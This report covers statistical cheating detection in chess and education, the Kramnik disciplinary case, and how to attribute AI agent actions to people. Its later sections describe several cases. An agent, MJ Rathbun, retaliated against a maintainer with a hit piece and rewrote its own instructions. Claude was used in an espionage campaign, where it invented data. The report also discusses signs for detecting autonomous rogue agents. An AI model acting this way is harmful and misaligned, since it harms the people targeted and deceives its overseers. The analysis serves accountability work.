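| z = 4 | 500 | 32 | 94% |

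An official who reads "1 in 740" as a 99.9% chance of guilt commits the prosecutor's fallacy. At z = 3, nearly three quarters of the flagged players are honest, because honest players outnumber cheats by 999 to 1.

The second row makes the test look better than it would be, since a higher threshold normally catches fewer cheats. If cheats' scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, half of them reach 3 but only 16% reach 4. A flag at 4 would then mean an 83% chance of cheating.

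The 94% is also an average over everyone above the threshold, including players with scores of 5 or 6. Suppose cheats' scores average 4, so half of them reach the threshold. A score of almost exactly 4 is then about 3,000 times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest player. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, that gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of cheating.

Errors in the assumptions can matter more than the choice of threshold. In each row below, the test still catches half of the cheats.

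| Assumption | Flag at z = 3 | Flag at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One player in 1,000 cheats | 27% | 94% |
| One in 100 cheats | 79% | 99% |
| One in 10,000 cheats | 4% | 61% |
| One in 1,000 cheats, but 5% of honest players are underrated by about 300 points | 11% | 66% |
| One in 1,000 cheats, but all scores are 10% too high | 14% | 78% |

The fourth row uses the earlier example of 200 positions, in which a player about 300 points stronger than his rating gained 1.4 on the z-score. At z = 4, these few underrated players account for almost nine tenths of the false flags. The last row gives the results without Regan's correction for moves that depend on one another.

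Other evidence can raise the starting probability. If an arbiter's independent evidence gives a player a one in ten chance of being a cheat, a flag at z = 3 raises it to about 98%. But the two pieces of evidence have to be separate. If an arbiter watches a player closely because of a high score and then finds the player's trips to the toilet suspicious, treating that suspicion as separate evidence partly counts the score twice.

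### Testing many players

Large numbers of tests produce false flags even when the model is perfect. If officials test 100,000 honest player-events (one player's games in one event), they should expect about 135 flags at z = 3 and about three at z = 4. The chance of at least one flag at z = 4 is 96%.

To keep the chance of any false flag to 5%, the officials would need a threshold of about 4.9. This would make the test much less sensitive. If cheats' scores averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the test would catch only 19% of them. The e-process described earlier limits false flags from repeated checks on one player, but it does not remove this trade-off across a large population.

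A correction also requires a complete count of the tests. An official screening program can record how many players it covered. A person who looks through public game records for something odd may try several statistics, periods and players, and publish only the most striking result. Nobody can then tell whether that result came from ten comparisons or ten thousand.

### What FIDE lets statistics prove

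Statistics alone can create a case against a chess player. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since November 18, 2024, a player is presumed to have cheated if an approved method gives them a z-score above an official threshold. The score can cover one game or a series of games or tournaments. The Czech version, chess.cz's *FAIR PLAY PRAVIDLA* (2025), refers to a burden of rebutting this presumption if FIDE's Fair Play Commission opens disciplinary proceedings.

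The chance to rebut matters because the rule compares the player with the fair play expected at a comparable Elo rating, and an improving junior could exceed the threshold honestly. A fair hearing would include recalculating the score with a realistic estimate of the player's strength, based on evidence such as recent results. Single games also need particular care, because Barnes and Hernandez-Castro found perfect games that were played honestly.

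Physical and behavioural evidence matters most when the score falls short. Under a table of amendments that FIDE (2024) prepared for the new rules, if the statistics from an online game are too weak to support the presumption, officials may still find cheating based on additional evidence, such as video, a grandmaster's opinion or other circumstances. Video of a second screen could add a great deal, but an opinion about the moves may add much less, since even experienced players did little better than chance in Smerdon and von Hippel's survey.

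Under the FIDE regulations, a player who breaks a monitoring rule, for example by turning off a required microphone, may receive a penalty, but the breach alone does not create a presumption of cheating.

FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission decides serious cases by asking whether the evidence satisfies it "comfortably". In sports law, this standard usually lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It has no fixed percentage, so a z-score cannot meet it automatically. Penalties can be severe. FIDE revoked Kirill Shevchenko's grandmaster title for cheating and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

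### Nakamura's winning streak

The best-known dispute about a rare result concerned Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players of blitz (fast chess). He scored 45.5 points out of 46 in a run of online games, winning 45 and drawing one. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, publicly suggested the streak was suspicious. Chess.com, where Nakamura played the games, found no cheating.

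Whether such a streak is surprising depends on the opponents and on how many games the player has played. Suppose a player is usually much stronger than his opponents and wins 85% of his games, draws 8% and loses 7%. In any 46 games chosen in advance, his chance of scoring at least 45.5 is about 1 in 330. But 20,000 games contain about 435 separate blocks of 46, and the chance that at least one block has such a score is 73%. The chance is higher still if streaks that run across two blocks are counted.

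Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov estimated that Nakamura had about a 99.6% chance of being innocent, or odds of about 249 to 1. They used Bayes' rule, which combines the odds of innocence before the streak with how much more likely the streak is under cheating than under honest play. Starting odds of 999 to 1 would give this result if the streak were four times as likely under cheating, and starting odds of 9,999 to 1 would give it if the streak were 40 times as likely.

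The first number is a judgement about how common cheating is among such players, and it cannot be worked out from the streak. If the starting odds were 99 to 1 against cheating and the streak were 40 times as likely under cheating, the chance of innocence would be only 71%. The estimate therefore illustrates the prosecutor's fallacy well, but its precision depends on assumptions that nobody can measure well.

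Experts including Regan, Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas later examined the suspicions for FIDE's Fair Play Commission, drawing also on work by Professor Rosenthal. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that they agreed Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found streaks within normal statistical variation. Regan analysed the games that Nakamura and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky had played in Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com tournament, and found no evidence that either had cheated.

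### The decision against Kramnik

That expert review was part of a disciplinary case against Kramnik himself. FIDE's Management Board complained about posts he had published between September 2023 and October 2025. In one, according to the complaint, he listed twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy". In others, he presented statistics about named players and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The Fair Play Commission filed a second complaint and asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

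Kramnik denied accusing anyone of cheating. He described his posts as requests for investigation and complained that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate. He also argued that the experts had misrepresented his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks" instead of winning streaks.

On July 3, 2026, a three-member chamber of the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. By two votes to one, it also found him guilty on six other charges, including unjustified accusations, reckless accusations of cheating and psychological abuse. It dismissed three charges, including one of reputational harm.

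The chamber's majority held that Kramnik lacked adequate grounds for public accusations, because nobody had validated his method and he had bypassed FIDE's confidential reporting procedure. The majority reasoned that even if his analysis had justified a private inquiry, it would not have justified naming players in public. The chamber did not rule that the method was wrong. Kramnik had not fully disclosed it or answered the investigators' questions, so the experts could assess only parts of it.

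The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the charges. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that a report based on fragments could not refute Kramnik's model. He also thought there were acceptable grounds for suspicion, citing public comments by other elite players about cheating in Titled Tuesday and about Naroditsky.

The majority answered the first point by asking how a reasonable reader would understand the posts as a whole. A list of names under the word "cheating" is hard to read as neutral data. On the second point, an accuser needs positive grounds for trusting a test, even though Arfa is right that the experts had not disproved the method. Without the full method, nobody else can estimate how many honest players it would flag. General comments about cheating in a tournament may raise the assumed base rate without identifying which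 players cheated.

The chamber imposed a two-year worldwide ban from FIDE competitions and official roles, with the second year suspended for a three-year probationary period. It also ordered twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. It rejected the proposed fine because it read the rules as allowing only one main penalty per breach.

*Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (Алешин, 2026) reported on July 10 that Kramnik had appealed the decision, alleging repeated procedural violations. He also appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September he announced a separate lawsuit in Lausanne, seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE.

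### What an accusation costs

The FIDE case file also contains evidence of how public suspicion affects players. The grandmaster David Navara described trouble sleeping and concentrating, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and his rating in rapid chess fell by 68 points. Kramnik denied accusing Navara or being responsible for his distress. He has sued Navara, Chess.com and another chess website for defamation.

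Friends of Naroditsky told FIDE that he had lost weight from stress and become obsessed with proving his innocence. He said in his last livestream that when he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions" (quoted in ABC News, *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, 2026). Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without suggesting that the accusations had caused it, and Kramnik denies any link.

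Players can suffer these harms without an official finding. A player charged by FIDE can see the evidence and appeal, but a player suspected on social media has no hearing that could clear him. The chamber noted that nobody responsible for the other detection systems uses them to publish data about named individuals. This is sensible because even an accurate screening test will flag some honest players.

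### Why a clean result does not prove innocence

No statistical test could have given Naroditsky the proof he wanted. A clean result is strong evidence of fair play only if the test would probably have caught the kind of cheating in question.

In Turk and Polson's simulations, a player who received eight engine moves per game had a 15% chance of being flagged within 40 games. Suppose other evidence gives a player a 20% chance of having cheated this way. After 40 games without a flag, that chance is still about 18%. If the suspected help were 20 moves per game, which the test nearly always caught, 40 games without a flag would bring the chance close to zero.

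When a test finds no sign of cheating, the investigator should state what that rules out, such as frequent help over a certain number of games. It would be unfair to hold the remaining uncertainty against the player in a disciplinary case, since it applies equally to every honest player.

### False flags in education and the limits of human review

The same calculation applies when universities check whether students used AI. If 100 of 1,000 students retyped AI answers and the rest worked unaided, the keystroke detector built by Roh and colleagues would flag all 100. With its false-positive rate of about 5%, it would also flag about 45 honest students, so nearly a third of the flagged students would be innocent.

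Repeated use makes this worse. A student who honestly completes ten assessments, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. But the errors may be related. If the detector reacts to a lasting habit, such as rarely revising a sentence, it could flag the same honest student repeatedly. A disciplinary panel might then mistake one repeated error for several independent pieces of evidence.

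People can correct some of these mistakes. A teacher can look at earlier drafts and ask the student to explain the answer. A chess official can notice that a run of engine moves came from memorized preparation, or that a young player is badly underrated. A hearing also lets the accused point out facts that nobody thought to include in the model.

But human judgement can add little if reviewers see only the same material. Suppose reviewers examine everyone flagged at z = 3 in the first table and are right 54% of the time about both cheats and honest players, as respondents in the chess survey were on average. Their agreement with a flag would raise the chance of cheating only from 27% to 30%, and they would clear almost half of the real cheats.

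In education, the 18 Korean speakers who read finished answers wrongly suspected AI help in 31% of the unaided ones. If their errors were independent of the detector's, they would clear 31 of the 45 honest students and wrongly confirm the suspicion against the other 14. They might also clear many students who had retyped AI answers.

Reviewers who know the score may simply agree with it. An organization can reduce this risk by hiding the score and mixing flagged cases with ordinary ones. If some of the ordinary cases come from supervised sessions in which nobody could have had help, the organization can also measure how often its reviewers accuse innocent people.

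## Working out whether a person directed an agent, and who is responsible

Reviewers can establish that an AI was involved in a harmful act and still not know who is responsible for it. This often happens with deployed agents because their instructions are usually private.

Suppose an AI agent at a small company deletes a folder of customer records. Investigators can tell from the logs that the agent issued the command, but they may not know who, if anyone, directed it to. An employee could have told the agent to delete that folder, asked it to free up disk space, or set it to tidy the server every night unattended. Responsibility is a separate question. The company may owe its customers compensation in all three cases, but it has the strongest grounds for disciplining the employee if he chose the folder.

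Identifying the system that acted, establishing who directed it and deciding who is responsible each require their own evidence. Logs and automation traces can identify the system, while messages, settings and testimony can show who directed it. Responsibility also depends on rules and on what people could have foreseen. Identifying a system does not always show who directed it. Gorwa and Guilbeault explain that, in an older use of the word "bot", security researchers used "spambot" for a computer that malware had infected and a third party controlled. An investigator who traced spam to such a computer had found the system that sent it, but the computer's owner had not directed it to do so.

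### Signs of human direction

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how outside investigators might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They proposed three kinds of evidence for distinguishing autonomous action from human-directed misuse of AI. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and investigation using public sources, but only three assessed these kinds of evidence.

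| Sign | Autonomous agent | Human-directed AI | The three experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous or extremely fast activity | Commands separated by waits | Unreliable, because it is easy to imitate |
| Decisions | Unusual routes around obstacles | A more direct path | Ambiguous in single steps, clearer over a whole operation |
| Output | Far more than the task requires | Limited to what the person wants | The most useful sign |

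On timing, one expert pointed out that attackers already randomize their intervals, and another expected a rogue AI to keep human hours. The third thought an agent might not need to imitate human timing, because with no deadline it could divide a large task into ordinary steps whose timing would look human anyway. Plainly automated accounts on Moltbook posted at irregular intervals, which supports the experts' caution about relying on timing.

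The experts saw almost no difference in how directed and autonomous systems respond to a single obstacle. One expected them to differ over a whole operation in how much they rely on others. Human attackers usually buy or share resources, whereas a rogue AI might do everything itself. But a directed agent might also do everything itself, so working alone may show only that an AI did most of the work.

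The experts preferred to judge by output because people have limited time and energy and tend to stop once they have what they want, while an agent may do far more than necessary. The experts would also be suspicious of an attack that used the skills of a state agency for a trivial purpose.

These expert judgements have not been tested empirically, since Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous rogue AI. Excessive output may also be weak evidence that nobody was directing the agent. For example, if 60% of unattended agents and 40% of directed ones produce excessive output, seeing it would raise the probability that an agent was unattended from 50% to only 60%.

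An investigator also has to know what the task was before deciding that the output exceeds it. An agent that rewrites an entire database has gone too far if someone asked it to correct one entry, but not if someone asked it to rebuild the database. The request would be much better evidence of direction than the amount of output. The amount of output is even less useful in the case of an assisted human, because a person who carries out an AI's advice by hand can do only as much as their time allows.

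One of the three experts, a cybersecurity professional, doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between a human acting alone and a human acting with AI, because he had carried out every attack in his work through software even before language models became common. He suggested that a blend of the two might become the default. He also said that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because this makes no difference to stopping it. Whether AI was involved can matter a great deal afterwards, when someone has to decide who was responsible.

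### An espionage campaign with human approval points

The company that runs a model can see much more than an outside investigator. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases.

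People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. Claude worked largely alone between these decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

The report gives two examples of how long each side worked.

| Stage | Claude | Human operator |
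|---|---|---|
| Finding and testing a way in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If we pair the shorter times together and the longer times together, people account for only about 3–5% of the total time. The human share therefore depends on whether we measure time or effort. Neither is a good measure of responsibility, because someone who spends five minutes deciding whose data to steal has made one of the most important decisions in the operation.

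Anthropic inferred Claude's autonomy partly from its speed. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. The company says this proves that Claude was working autonomously rather than as an interactive assistant. The speed does rule out a person approving every request, but an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic's other evidence was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material instead of explaining things to a human reader.

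Anthropic gives less detail about how it identified when humans gave approval, although the operators' messages to Claude would be an obvious source. Anthropic also has a stake in the report, which concerns its own product. One practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that dramatic accounts of AI behaviour can serve a company's commercial interests.

Claude's degree of autonomy mattered most to Anthropic's claim that this was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale, and much less to the operators' guilt. The operators picked the victims, approved the main steps, and deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They would be just as responsible if Claude had done half the work instead of 90%. They also had a practical reason to stay involved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes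 invented data, so someone had to check its results.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

Establishing whether a person directed an agent is much harder when the only person who knows is anonymous. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The software developer Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the agent replied with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite.

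At first, nobody claimed responsibility for the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged" AI agent and, citing the human activity behind Moltbook, warned that people were overhyping such systems.

The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's analysis of the operator's statement. The operator said MJ Rathbun's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually sent a short reply such as "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder reported that the operator also claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication.

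Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence for it | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 59 hours of continuous activity, long posts in quick succession, a later apology, the operator's statement | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
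| A person wrote it or prompted it in a chat, posing as an autonomous agent | No known earlier attack of this kind, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook | 5% |

The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was at work, but little evidence of whether the operator ordered the post. The operator could have ordered it with a single message, and the public record on GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, would have looked the same. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones. This suggests that different writers produced them, but the operator could have ordered the post without writing it.

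Much therefore depends on the operator's word. In the statement, the operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh, but also writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", because the rest of the statement describes very little guidance. Private message logs could show what the operator told the agent, but Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity.

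If the agent acted without instruction, the episode matters to safety researchers as a real example of an AI retaliating against someone who obstructed it. If the operator ordered the post, a person used a tool to harass someone. Shambaugh argued that the exact degree of autonomy made little difference to everyone else, because both cases show that personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace.

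A person is responsible for the post in every scenario he considers. He gives a 95% chance that the operator was running an agent that published it, and a 5% chance that a person produced it more directly. Whatever led to the post, the operator decided to keep the agent running for six days afterwards, without explaining why.

The operator's share of the blame depends partly on who wrote the agent's "soul document", a file that defined its personality. The file included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. An operator who wrote those lines could more easily have foreseen a hostile response. But the agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. If the agent added them, the operator is less to blame for the wording but still chose to run an agent that could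 rewrite its own instructions.

### How far people guided a biology search

The dispute over a discovery by Claude was about credit rather than blame. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have since adapted for editing genes, as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA. The new system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a similar pattern, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

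*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's team told Claude to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, while reading raw DNA near an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see repeats "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and checked the literature before filing its report.

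People therefore chose the subject, the database and the question. The agents searched and noticed the pattern, and people then reviewed the agents' reports and did the laboratory work. In the announcement, Anthropic also describes a new way of doing biology in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which could give a different impression of who did what. That phrase probably refers to the whole research programme, while "high-level direction" refers to the search.

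Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, questioned Anthropic's account. He said his team had already made the discovery and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. He called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Irish Times.

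Anthropic has better evidence than timing. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cite session transcripts showing that Claude recognized the repeats while examining the DNA directly. Such transcripts can show that nobody pointed out the pattern during the search, but not why people chose that enzyme family or what they had learned beforehand. People could narrow a search to a promising area before it runs for 21.5 hours without their input.

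Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing the full brief, the agents' standing instructions and the results of any earlier searches. Another laboratory could then run the same brief several times and count how often the agents flagged the pattern. If they flagged it often, that would suggest the model can find it reliably from that brief. Repeating the test with a broader brief would show how much the choice of enzyme family had helped.

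The dispute matters because much of the finding's importance rested on the AI's independence. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) called it a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". Other objections do not depend on who guided the search. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one biologist argues that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. If Mestre's team found the system first, it also has priority regardless of how Claude found it.

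### Blame when nobody chose the act

Philosophers have asked whether anyone is to blame when a machine does something no person chose. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

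MJ Rathbun partly fits this description. Its operator may not have expected it to attack a maintainer, and the agent could change its own instructions. But the gap is narrower than it first appears, because an operator who gives an agent a blog, tells it to have strong opinions and does not read its posts can foresee that it may publish something harmful, even without knowing whom it will target.

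Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers by placing the blame on the nearest human. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots suddenly had to take over.

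Human approval of an AI's decisions can create the same problem. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports of military officers approving targets selected with AI in as little as 20 seconds, without examining how the system had chosen them. The officers are still responsible for approving targets they had not checked, but blaming them alone would ignore whoever designed a procedure that left so little time for checking. An approval in a log is weak evidence of control unless the person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

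Another reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys an agent, or benefits from it, should answer for what it does, whether or not they directed the act. They chose to use an unpredictable system and can limit what it is allowed to do. Without this rule, people could avoid liability by supervising their agents less. Employers already pay for many of the harms their employees cause at work, including some they never ordered.

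This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A company can fairly owe damages for an accident it took reasonable care to prevent, but it would be strange to call the company malicious. "Whoever benefits" may include the user, an employer and the company that sells the agent. If a hidden defect in the model causes the harm, making the user pay for everything would be unfair, because only the developer could have fixed the defect.

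The table applies the three arguments to a false accusation that appears online.

| Who publishes it | Is there a responsibility gap? | Who might take too much blame? | Who answers under the deployer rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assisted human posts an AI's text by hand | Hardly, because the person can read it first | An employee whose job is to post whatever the AI writes | The person, or the employer who set up the arrangement |
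| A directed agent posts it on a user's command | Only for details the user did not choose | A user who approved a summary that left out the false claim | The user or the user's employer |
| An unattended agent writes and posts it | Possibly, if the operator had no reason to expect it | An employee nominally supervising too many agents | The operator, perhaps with the developer |

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a person uses AI as an assistant, because that person could have stopped each harmful action. A chess player who secretly copies an engine's moves chose to cheat and could have played his own, so he is not in a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over. The deployer rule matters most for unattended agents, because it makes the deployer compensate the victim even if nobody deserves much blame.

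### Agents in a user's account

A user's permission may also not be legally enough for an agent to act through that user's account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Comet was also one of the seven agents in the flight-booking experiment. Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer.

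In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Comet entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. A preliminary injunction reflects which side seems likely to win, so the ruling did not settle the law.

The judge's reasoning resembles that in an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that accessed people's Facebook accounts with their consent. A federal appeals court held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop.

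Under this reasoning, how closely the customer directed the agent matters little. Perplexity's software enters the account whether the customer names the exact product or lets the agent choose one. The same issue does not arise when a person asks a chatbot what to buy and then places the order by hand, because no outside agent enters the account.

Other law prevents deployers from shifting responsibility to the AI itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

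California has applied a similar principle more widely. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This doesn't make them liable for everything an agent does, because they can still dispute whether they could have foreseen the harm or argue that someone else shares the fault.

Evidence that a person directed the agent can still matter under such a law. American defamation claims generally require some fault by the defendant, such as carelessness about whether a statement is true. If Shambaugh sued in California, the operator of MJ Rathbun could not avoid liability just by blaming the agent, but the court would still need to know what instructions the operator wrote and what the operator knew before the post appeared.

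## Keeping records of human and agent actions in deployed systems

Investigators can seldom work out from an agent's behaviour what its operator ordered. A company that deploys its own agents can do better by recording who controls each action as it happens.

### One change to a company database

Suppose Maria, a customer support worker, asks an agent to merge duplicate records in her company's customer database. The agent finds 212 pairs of duplicates, shows her the list and starts merging once she approves it. After 150 merges she notices an error, stops the agent and corrects three records by hand. The company could keep six records of this work. One is the tool call, the command that the agent sends to another program.

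| Record | What it contains here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent credential | The agent's own identity, separate from Maria's login | Which system acted? |
| Delegation | Maria's name, permission to edit customer records, and an expiry time of 6 p.m. | Whom did the agent act for, and what could it do? |
| Instruction | Maria's request to merge duplicates | What did she ask for? |
| Approval | The list of 212 pairs as she saw it, and her click | What did she agree to? |
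| Tool call | Each command to the database, with the data before and after | What did the agent change? |
| Takeover | The time she stopped the agent, and three edits under her own login | When did control change hands? |

Comparing these records can show where something went wrong. If two different customers with the same name were on the list, Maria approved the agent's mistake; if not, the agent went beyond her approval. If the agent also blanked out old addresses, it did something the delegation allowed but nobody had asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

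Much of this information disappears if the agent uses Maria's login. The database would then record only that Maria merged 150 pairs, just as it would if she had made every change herself or left an agent running overnight. The company also could not block the agent without locking Maria out.

*AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to login standards, such as OAuth, that assume the user is a person. OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to another through a token, a kind of digital pass. An agent that replays its user's token destroys the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide. To get an "on-behalf-of" token instead, the agent presents its own credential along with the user's token, and the server issues a new token that names the agent and the user in separate fields. No widely deployed token format can yet verify a longer chain, such as when the agent passes part of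 the job to a second agent.

Even a complete record of a person's actions may not show that an AI helped. If Maria asks a chatbot on her phone how to fix the database and types in the commands herself, the database will record that she made the changes but not that an AI chose them. If she used the company's own chatbot, its logs could reveal the advice, just as the logs of a company that runs a poker solver can reveal that a player had help.

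### Delegation that other companies can check

When an agent works outside the company, for example by booking a flight, the airline also needs to know whom the agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing this with three tokens. The user first logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are, and receives a token that identifies her. She then registers her agent with the same provider, which gives the agent its own token. Finally, she signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The airline checks all three before it gives the agent access.

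Describing what the agent may do is the hard part. Plain language is easy to write, but terms like "sensitive data" are too vague to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into exact rules, such as a list of folders the agent may open. The user then corrects and approves the rules. They left testing the accuracy of these translations to later work.

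A valid delegation shows that the user authorized an agent to act within certain limits, but not who chose a particular action within them. An agent with permission to spend $500 on flights could buy the ticket its user named or pick one itself, so the airline would also need to see the user's instruction to tell a directed agent from an autonomous one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would cover telling agents from people in access systems, linking each agent to a specific user, and logging agents' actions. They also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorization so that nobody can later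 deny them. The project would begin with agents inside organizations, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a public website most needs to identify.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In one, two coalitions called for durable logs and "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution", according to Kotz's summary in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. By November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but still described the demonstration as planned. It was also still taking comments, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" ("super intelligence") in place of "AI".

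### Signed web requests

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a simpler system that lets a website recognize an agent without knowing who its user is. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the site's name, the public key's address, and the signature's start and expiry times. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature, which nobody could have produced without the private key.

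A valid signature shows that someone holding the key for that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The protocol also does not authenticate human users or define delegation. An online shop could therefore learn that an order came through a particular company's agent, but not whether the customer picked the product.

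The simplest valid signature is poor evidence of what the agent did, because it covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and the content, and a company that might later have to prove exactly what its agent ordered should have it do so.

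Several large companies had adopted the protocol by spring 2026. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer written before the end of April, OpenAI was signing requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Google was experimenting with signatures for one of its agents. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel could already check such signatures. The explainer gives April 30 as the deadline for submitting the specifications for approval as standards, but in September the protocol was still a working draft.

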